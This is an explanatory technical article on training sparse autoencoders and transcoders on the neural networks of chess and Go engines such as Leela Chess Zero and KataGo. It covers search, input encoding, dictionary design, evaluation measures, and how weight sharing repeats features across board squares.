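# Sparse autoencoders on the networks of chess and Go engines

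## Engine networks and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers hope that a feature stands for something a person can name. Most work with SAEs concerns language models, but a few researchers have applied them, or close relatives, to the networks inside chess engines, chiefly Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers develop. Chess has the advantage that its rules are exact, so if someone proposes that a feature means "an enemy rook attacks this square", a short program can check the claim on thousands of boards.

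There is little published evidence, and most of it comes from two papers. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained SAEs on Leela's older convolutional networks. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied one of Leela's newer transformers. Instead of SAEs, which reconstruct their own input, they used transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that reproduce a layer's output from its input.

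### The network and the search

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Leela's main component is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the coefficients in these steps, called weights, and the intermediate results are called activations. The network takes a position s and outputs (p, v) = f(s). The policy p gives a probability for every move, and the value v estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

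The engine does not just play the move with the highest policy. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows promising moves down a growing tree of positions, calls the network at each new position, and carries the values back up. At every branching point the search takes the move a with the highest score

U(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far below the move, P(a) is the move's policy probability, n(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all the moves at that point, and c is a constant. Take c = 1 and two moves after 16 visits. The first has Q = 0.3, P = 0.6 and 15 visits, and scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.45. The second has Q = 0.2, P = 0.3 and one visit, and scores 0.2 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 0.8. The search tries the second move next, although the first has a higher value and policy probability, because the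 second has been visited only once. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. Searching selectively lets an engine play well while examining fewer positions. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine of the day, and did not lose a game in their 100-game match.

Training uses the same search. The program plays against itself, with 800 simulations per move in AlphaZero's case, and records for each position the share of visits π that each move received and the eventual result z. The weights then change so as to reduce

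(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing. The first part pulls the value towards the real result. The second pulls the policy towards the search's distribution of visits, so that the network comes to predict in one pass what the search concluded after hundreds.

### A position's way through Leela's convolutional network

Leela's input is a stack of 112 planes, each an 8×8 grid of numbers. Of these, 104 describe the current position and the seven before it, with 13 planes for each position: six for the pieces of the player to move (one per piece type, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands), six for the opponent's pieces, and one that marks a repeated position. The other eight planes each have the same value on every square and hold game data such as castling rights, the colour to move and the count of moves towards the fifty-move rule.

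The planes distinguish "mine" from "yours" rather than White from Black, and the program flips the board to match. When Black is to move, the first and eighth ranks swap, as do the second and seventh, and so on, while every file stays where it was. A black king on g8 with Black to move therefore enters the network as "own king on g1", exactly as a white king on g1 does with White to move. A white rook on a1, with Black to move, enters as an opponent's rook on a8. The program orients all eight boards for the player now on move. Own pawns always advance up the grid and promote on the eighth rank, so the network doesn't have to learn everything twice. The flip can mislead anyone who studies the activations, because the network's a1 is the diagram's a8 whenever Black is to move. As Poupart points out, two nearly identical boards can also enter the network in quite different forms if different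 sides are on move.

A first convolution turns the 112 planes into a fixed number of channels. With 256 channels, for example, the network holds 256 numbers for each square, and this list is called the square vector. The data then passes through a tower of identical blocks, which the Leela Chess Zero documentation describes layer by layer. Typical networks have 10 blocks with 128 channels, 20 with 256, or 24 with 320.

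A 3×3 convolution computes the new vector of a square from the old vectors of that square and its eight neighbours. It uses the same weights at every square, a property known as weight sharing. With 256 channels one such layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, biases aside, and applies all of them 64 times over. Each block contains two of these convolutions and then a step with the name squeeze-and-excitation, which works on whole channels:

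- It averages each channel over the 64 squares, which leaves one number per channel.
- It passes those averages through a narrow layer of about 32 units and out again to two numbers per channel, W and B.
- It squashes W to a factor between 0 and 1, multiplies the channel by that factor on every square, and adds B.

Finally, the block adds its result to its input vectors and sets negative sums to zero. Engineers call the tower a residual network because of this addition, which lets each block adjust the representation it receives instead of building a new one.

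Each convolution moves information only one square, so, as Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains, information about the piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1. With one convolution at the input and two in each block, it arrives in the third block at the earliest. Squeeze-and-excitation carries information across the whole board at once, but only as averages, which don't show which square a piece is on.

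Three heads turn the final vectors into outputs. The policy head has 1,858 entries. Of these, 1,792 cover the 1,456 queen moves and 336 knight moves possible from all the squares of an empty board. The other 66 are for promotions. A pawn can reach the last rank in 22 ways, and each needs three extra entries because the ordinary entry stands for promotion to a knight. The second head gives probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The engine subtracts the loss probability from the win probability to get the value, so 50, 30 and 20 per cent give 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The third head estimates how many more moves the game will last, which lets the engine favour a quick win over a slow one. Haque (2021) reports that Leela's developers added the last two heads after AlphaZero, and that Leela passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020.

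### Transformers and Go networks

Since 2022 the Leela project has replaced convolutions with transformers, the architecture behind language models. Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are roughly words. Leela's transformer treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, with the same flip for the side to move. In each layer, every square collects information from all the others through attention, a weighted mixture whose weights the network computes anew for each position. This lets two squares at opposite ends of a diagonal exchange information in a single layer. An added component adjusts the weights to the geometry of chess, so that squares a rook's or a knight's move apart count as close.

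The project's strongest convolutional network, T78, has 194.5 million parameters. The transformer BT4, from February 2024, has 191.3 million and needs about 40 per cent less computation per position. Without search, BT4 is some 270 Elo points stronger than T78, which corresponds to an expected score of about 83 per cent. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Chessformer* that the transformer design still adds more than 100 points with full search, and they report tournament victories over Stockfish.

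For dictionary training, convolutional and transformer networks are similar in that both keep one vector per square (1,024 numbers in BT4) and apply most of their weights identically to all 64 squares. But a transformer also receives a learned code for each square's place on the board, and from BT3 onwards every square's vector also includes a projection of the entire position before the first layer. A vector in an early convolutional block depends mostly on nearby squares, while a BT4 vector can depend on the whole board from the first layer. Results from one design therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the other, and neither Poupart nor Lin and colleagues tested whether they do.

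Go networks resemble Leela's convolutional networks but use a bigger grid. AlphaZero's Go version has 17 input planes of 19×19 points and 362 possible moves (a stone on any of the 361 points, or a pass). *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, an engine whose network accepts boards from 9×9 to 19×19. The network takes ten numbers about the game as a whole and 18 yes-or-no values per point, some of which encode how many liberties (adjacent empty points) a group of stones has. These inputs pass through a tower of residual blocks, then to policy and value heads.

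Silver and colleagues argued that Go suits convolutions better than chess does. Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on adjacent points, whereas a chess pawn can move two squares from its second rank and a queen can cross the board in one move. Go's rules also stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so each position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, trained on all eight versions of every position and evaluated a randomly chosen one during search. AlphaZero dropped both practices because chess and shogi lack these symmetries. For example, kingside and queenside castling differ, and pawns only move forward.

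### Why single channels are hard to read

An obvious way to study such a network is to look at the boards and squares where one channel's value is high, but these examples often have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity, and the paper's leading explanation for it is superposition. In superposition, a network represents many more concepts than it has units. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, which is a particular combination of all the units. The directions overlap a little, which is workable if only a few concepts apply at any moment. A 256-dimensional space can hold far more than 256 directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Each unit then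 contributes to many concepts.

Units can mix meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues also trained networks in which only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the units still mixed meanings. This happens because a unit that covers two cases vaguely can reduce the training loss more than a unit that covers one case precisely.

There is one direct measurement of whether chess networks have the same problem. Lin and colleagues asked three chess players, rated roughly 1000, 2000 and 2100, to score how consistent a unit's activations looked, from 1 to 5, without knowing which kind of unit it was. Single neurons in BT4's per-square layers averaged 2.05, and transcoder features averaged 4.15. The comparison used only three raters and was limited to transcoders on one transformer. Poupart reported no comparable scores for the channels of the convolutional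 networks.

### How the autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions. Write h for a vector of activations, for instance one square vector. The encoder computes the strength of every feature,

f = ReLU(E h + a),

where E is a matrix of learned weights, a is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder adds the features back together,

ĥ = D f + b.

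Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant vector. The dictionary is larger than h, often many times larger, so there are countless ways to rebuild h. Training settles on a sparse one by minimising, on average over many activations,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The engine network does not change during this training.

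A toy case shows the effect. Suppose a square vector has four channels and reads h = (4, 2, 4, 2). The dictionary has five features, two of which matter here: A, with direction (½, ½, ½, ½), means "an enemy rook attacks this square", and B, with direction (½, −½, ½, −½), means "an own pawn stands here". Let the encoder multiply h by each direction. For A it gets 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 and for B 2 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. Two other features, with directions (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½), get 0. The fifth has direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and gets 4, but a learned offset of −4 brings it down to zero. The decoder then computes

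6 × (½, ½, ½, ½) + 2 × (½, −½, ½, −½) = (3, 3, 3, 3) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (4, 2, 4, 2),

and the reconstruction is exact. All four channels were active, yet two features account for them. The first channel alone would have been no help: it reads 4 here, and it would also read 4 if A had strength 8 and there were no pawn at all. The penalty, for its part, favours the two-feature account. A dictionary with one entry per channel would also rebuild h perfectly, with strengths 4, 2, 4 and 2, but at a penalty of 12λ against 8λ.

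The penalty pulls the strengths slightly below their true values. With λ = 0.2, the loss in this example is lowest at strengths of 5.9 and 1.9, because the penalty falls by more than the small error adds to the loss. A dictionary could also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the directions at length 1; Poupart multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Lin and colleagues use no penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths for each input.

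Three measures recur in this literature. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. R² is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for. An R² of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. A larger λ lowers both L0 and R², so greater sparsity comes with worse reconstruction. A dead feature is never or almost never active; Poupart sets the threshold at 0.1 per cent of inputs. Dead features waste room in the dictionary, so Bricken and colleagues periodically reset theirs to match activations that the rest of the dictionary reconstructs badly.

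The main dictionary in Poupart has 2,048 features for activations of 256 numbers. Its L0 is about 73, so an input activates about 3.5 per cent of the features. That is still a long list for a person to go through, even though 73 numbers are fewer than the original 256. Its R² is 0.81, so about a fifth of the variance is missing, and R² does not measure whether that fifth matters for the choice of move.

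These figures also don't measure whether the features are meaningful. Bricken and colleagues want three further things from a good dictionary: a person can describe when a feature is active, changing the feature has downstream effects that fit the description, and the features together account for a substantial part of what the layer does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) argues that without a known right answer, nobody can verify whether a feature is something the network uses or a geometric by-product of the reconstruction. Chess only partly answers this objection. The rules can confirm that a feature is active on exactly the squares a rook attacks, but someone has to alter the feature and see whether the move changes to find out whether the network relies on it.

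The experimenter also has to decide what counts as one input. A per-square dictionary trains on single square vectors and gives each feature 64 strengths per position, which can be drawn as a heatmap on the board. A whole-board dictionary trains on all 64 vectors joined together. Poupart's contrastive variant trains on pairs, one from a good continuation and one from a worse one, to isolate what distinguishes them.

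### What engines might teach

This work aims to find more than familiar concepts such as rook attacks. Engines play better than any human, and Monroe and colleagues observe that their play remains opaque even to experts. If part of that strength rests on concepts that no human has formulated, the networks' activations might contain them. Lin and colleagues hope to extract such knowledge. They cite earlier work by Schut and colleagues, which found concepts in AlphaZero that were particular to the machine but could be taught to people.

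The linear probe, an older tool, is of limited use for finding new concepts. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations, and it needs labelled examples, so its user has to have the concept beforehand. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find features that matter to the engine and match nothing in chess literature. These are the most interesting discoveries, but without labels they are also the hardest to tell apart from noise.

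Some evidence suggests that the activations hold more than the output shows. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the intermediate layers of a 15-layer Leela transformer into move choices. They found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer already favoured the winning move but the final output gave a different, usually quieter, move. They recovered 71.7 per cent of these solutions by pushing the activations away from the network's preference for safe play. They used no sparse dictionary, but a good one ought to reveal hidden solutions of this kind.

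Claims about superhuman knowledge need qualifying because the superhuman player is the network together with its search, and the dictionaries cover only the network. Lin and colleagues rate BT4 at grandmaster level without search. Sandmann and colleagues studied a somewhat smaller transformer, which reached ratings between about 2100 and 2300 on Lichess when playing without search and with some randomness in its opening moves. Many human players exceed those ratings.

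## How a dictionary is trained on board activations

To train a dictionary, researchers choose a set of positions, run the engine network on each one, and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then split these activations into training vectors, train the dictionary on them, and inspect the resulting features. Most of the important decisions come before training, and they limit what the dictionary can find. For example, if no position in the set involves a promotion to a knight, the dictionary can't learn a feature for it.

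### Per-square and whole-board dictionaries

In a convolutional network with 256 channels, the activations for one chess position after any block form an array of 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. There are two main ways to turn this array into training vectors.

A per-square dictionary gets 64 training vectors from each position and treats them alike. With 2,048 features, the encoder and the decoder each have 2,048 × 256 = 524,288 weights. The dictionary isn't given the square each vector comes from, so a feature can depend on location only if the activations contain that information. A feature's 64 strengths in a position, drawn on the board, form its activation map.

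A whole-board dictionary takes one joined vector of 16,384 numbers from each position, and its encoder and decoder need about 33.6 million weights each. Each feature has a single strength per position, and its direction contains a value for every channel on every square, so it can represent an arrangement that spans the board, such as kings castled on opposite wings, even if it doesn't show up in any single square's vector. However, training has to fit 64 times as many weights as for a single-square dictionary, from a sixty-fourth as many examples, and a pattern that can occur anywhere may need a separate feature for each square.

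Poupart chose per-square dictionaries, as did Lin and colleagues. Such a dictionary can still capture information about distant squares, because the network can move that information into a square's vector. For example, in BT4's last layer, Lin and colleagues found a feature that tends to be active all over the board when the network's value for the position is above 0.8.

### An earlier decomposition of AlphaZero

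Three years before Poupart's paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used an older technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, to break up AlphaZero's activations. This technique approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. It suits AlphaZero's network because each of the 20 blocks ends by setting negative values to zero.

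For each block, they took 10,000 randomly selected positions and stacked the square vectors into a table Z. It had 640,000 rows, one for each square of each position, and 256 columns, one for each channel. They then looked for two tables with

Z ≈ Ω F.

F has 36 rows, called factors, each a list of 256 channel values. Ω gives every square 36 weights, one per factor. The method chooses both tables to minimise the squared error. A factor corresponds to a feature's direction, and its weights correspond to the feature's strengths, so one can also draw the weights as a heatmap.

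The factorisation differs from an SAE in important ways. It compresses the vectors, using 36 factors for 256 channels, whereas an SAE's dictionary has more entries than the vectors have channels. No penalty limits how many factors are active on a square. Factors also can't have negative entries, which rules out directions such as (½, −½, ½, −½), which stood for an own pawn in the toy example above. Finding the factor activations for a new position requires another minimisation, whereas an SAE needs only one pass through its encoder.

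Some of the factors were easy to read. One in the first block shows diagonal moves for the player to move, but only those of up to three squares towards the upper right. Longer moves appear in later blocks, which McGrath and colleagues attribute to the short reach of the convolutions. Other factors do the same for the opponent's diagonal moves. A factor in the third block counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would be useful for calculating exchanges. Another appears to rate candidate moves. In the published example, it is strong on d2, where the opponent has left a queen hanging.

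Most of the factors in later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, or that some factors may be too complex to understand without tracing the layers before them. They also suggest that the numbers stored for a square may not concern that square and its surroundings. Every heatmap in this field assumes that they do. The network's layout encourages this, but nothing in the training enforces it.

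They displayed each factor on 50 random positions, and their interpretations of the clear factors fit most of those positions. Random positions are a fairer sample than the ones where a factor is strongest, which researchers usually examine. Still, they would treat an interpretation as definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input, and they report no such test for these factors.

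### Positions and inputs

Poupart started from about 20,000 games in the archives of TCEC, a tournament for chess engines, and reports that they yielded 20 million boards. These figures are hard to reconcile, because they imply about 1,000 positions per game, several times the length of a normal game. He left out the prescribed opening moves and kept only positions at least 20 plies into a game (a ply is one move by one side). He drew 200,000 of the remaining boards at random for training and 20,000 for testing. He then had the network play out better and worse continuations from each, and recorded activations for both the starting positions and the later ones.

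Lin and colleagues used rated games from Lichess, a free chess site where most players are amateurs. They sampled 800 million square vectors for training and 100 million for analysis. If they used all 64 squares of each position, the training set covers 12.5 million positions.

Amateurs overlook mates and leave pieces hanging far more often than engines do. A dictionary trained on engine games therefore probably has fewer examples of simple tactics to learn from, although Poupart's worse continuations will have added some weak moves. Neither paper includes a dictionary retrained on the other kind of game, so it's unclear how much the features depend on the choice of games.

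Poupart trains his main dictionary on what he calls "latent pixels", meaning single squares. Each input joins two vectors, one from the starting position and one from a later position. He gives the activation dimension as 256, but it is unclear whether this is the length of the joined input, with 128 numbers per square vector, or the length of each square vector, which would make the joined input 512 numbers long.

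The first reading, that each input joins a square's vectors from two positions, looks more likely. The dictionaries in lczero-planning's *saes*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, are in a folder named after lc0-10-4238, which suggests they were trained on a 10-layer network that Poupart labels with an Elo rating of 4238. Leela's typical 10-block networks have 128 channels, and two vectors of 128 numbers make 256. But Poupart doesn't give the number of channels, so this is an inference. If it is right, the 73 features active on an average input describe a square in two positions, or about 36 features per position.

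Poupart also doesn't state which layer the main dictionary comes from. On his website, he says one of the reviewers' criticisms was that missing details like this make the method hard to replicate.

### Dictionaries for the parts of a transformer

Each of BT4's 15 layers has an attention module, which moves information between squares, and an MLP, a small network that then processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained one dictionary for each module, 30 in all. Each dictionary has 16,384 features, for a total of almost half a million.

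The dictionaries for the MLPs are transcoders. Let x be the 1,024 numbers that enter the MLP at one square. The transcoder computes

z = TopK(E x + a), ŷ = D z + b,

and training brings ŷ as close as possible to the MLP's actual output y. TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets all others to zero. A transcoder feature therefore stands for part of what the MLP does to its input, whereas an SAE feature only stands for something present in the activations.

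Attention needs a different design, because what a square receives depends on the other squares. The original module in BT4 has 32 attention heads, each of which computes its own weighted mixture of the squares. Lin and colleagues approximate the 32 heads with 16,384 much simpler ones and call the result a low-rank sparse attention module, or Lorsa. Each of these small heads counts as a feature and carries only one number per square:

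- It computes a value vⱼ for each square j from that square's vector.
- It computes attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which set how much square i takes from square j.
- Its strength on square i is the sum of Aᵢⱼ vⱼ over all 64 squares.
- It adds its direction, multiplied by this strength, to the module's output at square i, provided that it is among the strongest features there.

The terms in the sum show where the feature's strength comes from. If h7 gives d3 a weight of 0.75, and the value at d3 is 4, then d3 contributes 3 to the feature's strength on h7. A researcher can then draw an arrow from d3 to h7, which an ordinary activation map doesn't allow. Training began with BT4's own attention weights, including those of the component that adjusts attention to the geometry of chess, so that it would stay close to the original computation.

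### Keeping the number of active features down

The two recipes enforce sparsity in different ways. The basic loss in Poupart, before he adds the contrastive terms, is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖Dᵢ‖,

where Dᵢ is the direction of feature i and ‖Dᵢ‖ is its length. Weighting by length removes any gain from shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to match. Without the weighting, training could make the penalty tiny while hundreds of faint features stayed active, and it would have little reason to switch any of them off.

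Poupart trained dictionaries with a range of values for λ and picked one that balanced sparsity against accuracy. The main dictionary has an L0 of 73 and an R² of 0.81. Both values are almost the same on validation data as on training data, so the dictionary has not merely memorised its training boards. Some features are active far more often than others. Of the 2,048 features, 153 are dead, while 177 are active on more than a tenth of all inputs. Those 177 account for more than 17 of the 73 features active on an average input, and a feature that is active so often is unlikely to have a narrow chess meaning.

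Lin and colleagues use TopK, which has no λ to choose. They set K to 30, so each dictionary uses 30 of its 16,384 features on every square, or about 0.2 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent in Poupart's. TopK also keeps the strengths of the selected features at full size, whereas a penalty shrinks them. The drawback is that every square gets 30 features, whether it is an empty corner or the square where mate is about to happen. An additional term in the loss reduces the number of dead features.

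Lin and colleagues report two measures of reconstruction quality. The first is the average length of the error divided by the average length of the true output, and it stays below 0.3 for all 30 modules. The second is the explained variance (R²), which stays above 0.6. Explained variance is lowest for the attention modules in the middle layers, which they link to the more complex movement of information at that depth.

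A reconstruction can have an error of less than 30 per cent and an R² of only 0.6. Suppose the outputs have a squared length of 100, of which 75 comes from an average vector that is the same for all inputs, and the error has a length of 3. The error is 30 per cent of the output's length of 10, but its square, 9, is 36 per cent of the 25 that varies between inputs, so R² is 0.64. R² is the more demanding measure here because reproducing only the average gives an R² of zero.

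Poupart's 0.81 and the figures for BT4 don't show which training method is better. Poupart's dictionary reconstructs recorded activations of a convolutional network, while those of Lin and colleagues use fewer active features to predict what individual modules of a transformer will add.

### Layers and checkpoints

Poupart also trained ordinary SAEs, without the contrastive terms, on the layers of a 10-layer network at four stages of its training. He names these checkpoints after their Elo ratings of 1893, 3051, 4012 and 4238. The best human players are rated a little above 2800, so the higher numbers are better read as a ranking of the checkpoints than as ratings on the human scale.

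He found that L0 generally rises from earlier layers to later ones and is lower in the stronger checkpoints. He thinks later layers hold more refined and complex information, while training compresses it, possibly into sharper features. He warns that one must draw conclusions with care.

Part of the trend could come from the scale of the activations alone, because L0 depends on it. If all the activations in a layer double, the squared error quadruples but the penalty only doubles. This has the same effect as halving λ, so more features stay active. Poupart notes that the layers and checkpoints differ in scale, as well as in their averages and main directions of variation. A fair comparison would hold R² constant across layers, but he gives neither R² nor λ for these dictionaries.

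He also looked for features that recur across networks. He compared the boards that most activate each feature in the last layer of the 4238 checkpoint with those that most activate features in every layer of the 4012 checkpoint. The overlaps suggested to him that earlier layers have more universal features. Some overlaps reached 100 per cent, which might mean that both networks learned the same feature. He points out that it might also mean the features are active on too many boards, in which case a match is weak evidence that they are the same.

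### Reconstruction and playing strength

A high R² does not guarantee that the engine would play as well on the reconstruction as on the original activations. Suppose a layer has only two channels. The first has a variance of 99 and does not affect the rest of the network. The second has a variance of 1 and determines which of two moves the policy prefers. A dictionary that copies the first channel perfectly and always outputs the second channel's average has an R² of 0.99, but with its reconstruction, the policy's preference between the two moves no longer depends on the position.

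R² is also an average over millions of squares, most of which matter little to the next move. A dictionary can therefore score well and still poorly reconstruct the one square on which a combination depends. When every module has its own dictionary, as in BT4, small errors in early layers may also grow as later layers process them.

The direct test is to substitute the reconstruction for the activations, run the remaining layers, and check whether the network still ranks the same moves highest. Neither paper reports this test. Poupart came closer in a later experiment, presented on a poster. He first measured the network's perplexity on Lichess puzzles, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the right moves. He then replaced the activations with their reconstructions, recorded R², and removed features one at a time to see how perplexity and R² changed. But he shows the results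 only as a density plot of the effects of individual features. He doesn't report how much the substitution itself raised perplexity, or how many puzzles the network still solved. He also lists "SAE generalisation issues" among the limitations, without explaining them.

Lin and colleagues tested the original BT4 network without search on 85,000 mating puzzles, and its accuracy ranged from 99.6 per cent for mate in one to 70.7 per cent for mate in five. Repeating the test with the 30 dictionaries in place of the modules would have shown how much playing strength the dictionaries preserve.

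In their experiments on individual features, they remove a feature by subtracting its contribution from the original activations and leaving everything else unchanged, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the probability of a move then drops, the feature's contribution mattered to that move. Much of the network's play may still depend on the unreconstructed remainder, and removing features one at a time can't show how much.

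## How weight sharing repeats a feature across squares

A convolutional network gives a pattern almost the same channel values wherever it occurs on the board, so a per-square dictionary can represent "an enemy rook attacks this square" with one feature. A whole-board dictionary may need 64 features, one for each square, because its input joins the channel values of all the squares into one vector, and the pattern's values land in a different part of that vector each time.

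### Shifting a pattern

A convolution computes the new vector of square p as

y(p) = Σ W(o) x(p + o) + b.

Here x holds the old vectors, o runs over nine offsets (the square itself and its eight neighbours), and W(o) is the table of weights for that offset. The weights depend on the offset but not on p. Now slide everything on the board by a step t, so that the new input is x′(p) = x(p − t). The output becomes

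y′(p) = Σ W(o) x(p − t + o) + b = y(p − t),

which is the old output moved by the same step. This property is translation equivariance: shift the input, and the output shifts with it. The other operations in a residual block treat all squares alike, so the whole tower has the property too, as long as the pattern stays clear of the edges.

Convolutions share weights across shifts, but not across reflections or rotations. If an own knight on f3 with an own pawn on g2 produces the vector v at f3 after the first convolution, then the same pieces on c3 and d2 produce exactly v at c3, as long as the other seven squares around the knight also hold the same pieces. The mirror image, with the knight on c3 and the pawn on b2, generally produces a different vector, because the weights for the lower-left neighbour differ from those for the lower-right one.

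A per-square dictionary fits this structure well because it computes the strengths f(p) = ReLU(E h(p) + a) with the same E and a on every square, which makes it a convolution with a window of one square. The vector v therefore activates the same features on f3 and c3, with the same strengths. The pattern needs one feature, and that feature's activation map shows where the pattern is on the board.

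### Sixty-four copies of one pattern

A whole-board dictionary works with the joined vector of 16,384 numbers, which has a block of 256 for each square. The knight pattern on f3 puts v into the block for f3, and the same pattern on c3 puts v into the block for c3. These two contributions share no non-zero entries, so they are at right angles, and the dictionary cannot relate them.

A single feature can't reconstruct the pattern well on every square. Suppose v has length 1 and the pattern occurs on one square at a time, with all 64 equally likely. A feature that treats the squares alike has v/8 in every block, so its direction also has length 1. Its best reconstruction of the pattern on c3 has strength 1/8 and puts v/64 into every block. The squared error is 63/64, so the feature accounts for less than 2 per cent of the pattern, and no other single direction does better on average. A full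 reconstruction takes 64 features, one for each square. The sparsity penalty doesn't discourage these copies, because only the copy for the square where the pattern occurs is active and the other 63 add nothing to the penalty.

For an illustrative network with 256 channels, this leads to very different sizes:

| Dictionary | Numbers per input | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-square, chess or Go | 256 | 2,048 | 1.05 million |
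| Whole-board, chess | 16,384 | up to 131,072 | up to 4.3 billion |
| Whole-board, 19×19 Go | 92,416 | up to 739,328 | up to 137 billion |

Counting encoder and decoder weights but not offsets, the whole-board dictionary for chess has 4,096 times as many weights as the per-square dictionary, because it has 64 times as many features and each is 64 times as long. If every copy of a feature describes only its own square, more than 98 per cent of those weights should be zero, but training has to bring each one to zero separately. In Go, each feature can have up to 361 copies. A whole-board dictionary for Go also fits only one board size, while a per-point dictionary could run on any board that KataGo accepts.

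The table gives calculated upper bounds, not measurements, and many patterns need fewer copies. Pawns never stand on the first or eighth rank, so a feature for an own pawn needs at most 48 copies. An arrangement that spans the board, such as kings castled on opposite wings, may need only one. Training also can't produce 131,072 features unless someone makes the dictionary that large. A whole-board dictionary with only 2,048 features has room for 32 patterns with 64 copies each, so it would probably drop rarer patterns or use one feature for several squares.

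### Effects on counts, data and labels

Copies of a feature on different squares make a dictionary seem to contain more distinct patterns than it does. A researcher using the large chess dictionary could report 131,072 features even though the activations contain only 2,048 different local patterns.

They also distort the number of dead features. Poupart counts a feature as dead if it is active on less than 0.1 per cent of inputs. Suppose a pattern occurs on 0.2 per cent of all squares, and three quarters of its occurrences fall on eight central squares. In a per-square dictionary, its feature is active on 0.2 per cent of inputs and does not count as dead. In a whole-board dictionary, each of the eight central copies is active on 1.2 per cent of boards, but each of the other 56 is active on less than 0.06 per cent, so those 56 count as dead.

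In the same example, copying divides up the training data. From 200,000 positions, the number in Poupart's training set, the per-square feature gets 25,600 examples, while a central copy gets 2,400 and an outlying copy gets about 114. The outlying copies will have noisier directions, if training forms them at all.

Labeling features takes longer as the number of copies grows. At one minute per feature, 2,048 features take 34 hours and 131,072 take almost 2,200. Wrong labels also become more likely. Someone who looks at the boards that most activate the a1 copy of a rook-attack feature will find something happening on a1 every time, and may conclude that the feature is about a1 rather than rooks. In experiments, removing one copy tests the pattern on only one square. To learn whether the network relies on the pattern in general, the experimenter has to find all the copies and remove them together.

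### Where exact repetition fails

Real networks repeat a pattern's vector only approximately, partly because of the edge of the board. After the first convolution, a square's vector depends on a 3×3 window, which fits on the board around 36 of the 64 squares. After the first residual block, which adds two more convolutions, the window is 7×7 and fits only around d4, d5, e4 and e5. On every other square it extends past an edge, where the network fills in zeros, so a pattern's vector can change as the pattern gets closer to the side of the board. On a Go board, a 7×7 window fits around 169 of the 361 points, but after nine convolutions the window is as wide as the board. In later layers, then, shared weights make it plausible that a pattern has the same vector on two squares, but the architecture no longer guarantees it, so it has to be confirmed by measurement.

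Squeeze-and-excitation, which rescales each channel according to its average over the board, causes a different problem. Shifting the entire position leaves the averages unchanged, so this step preserves equivariance. But the same local pattern usually occurs among different pieces in different games, which changes the averages. Suppose the pattern has the value 2 in each of two channels. If one board scales the channels by 0.9 and 0.5, and another by 0.3 and 0.9, the values become (1.8, 1.0) and (0.6, 1.8). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is only 0.74. The block then adds its input, which makes the two vectors more alike again.

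Some of a pawn's moves depend on its rank. An own pawn attacks the squares diagonally ahead of it on any rank, so one feature can cover these attacks. But it can advance two squares only from the second rank, and it promotes only on the eighth. A network that plays well has to treat pawns on these ranks differently, so it may develop separate directions for them during training. Because pawns move in only one direction, turning a pawn formation upside down also changes which squares it attacks.

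Leela's transformers depart furthest from exact repetition because their input includes a code for each square. In the network that Sandmann and colleagues describe, the code has 64 entries, one for every square on the board. An entry is 1 if some piece could move there from the given square on an empty board, −1 for the square itself, and 0 otherwise. The code for a1 contains 23 ones, and the code for d4 contains 35. The network appends this code to the square's 112 input values and combines all 176 numbers into the square's first vector. A knight on f3 and a knight on c3 have the same piece information but different square codes, so the vectors for the two squares can differ even when the surroundings match.

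The transformer still shares MLP weights across squares, as *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes. An MLP can respond to enemy knights on any square most simply if the knights' vectors share a direction. Training therefore favors a shared direction, but the architecture does not guarantee one as a convolution would.

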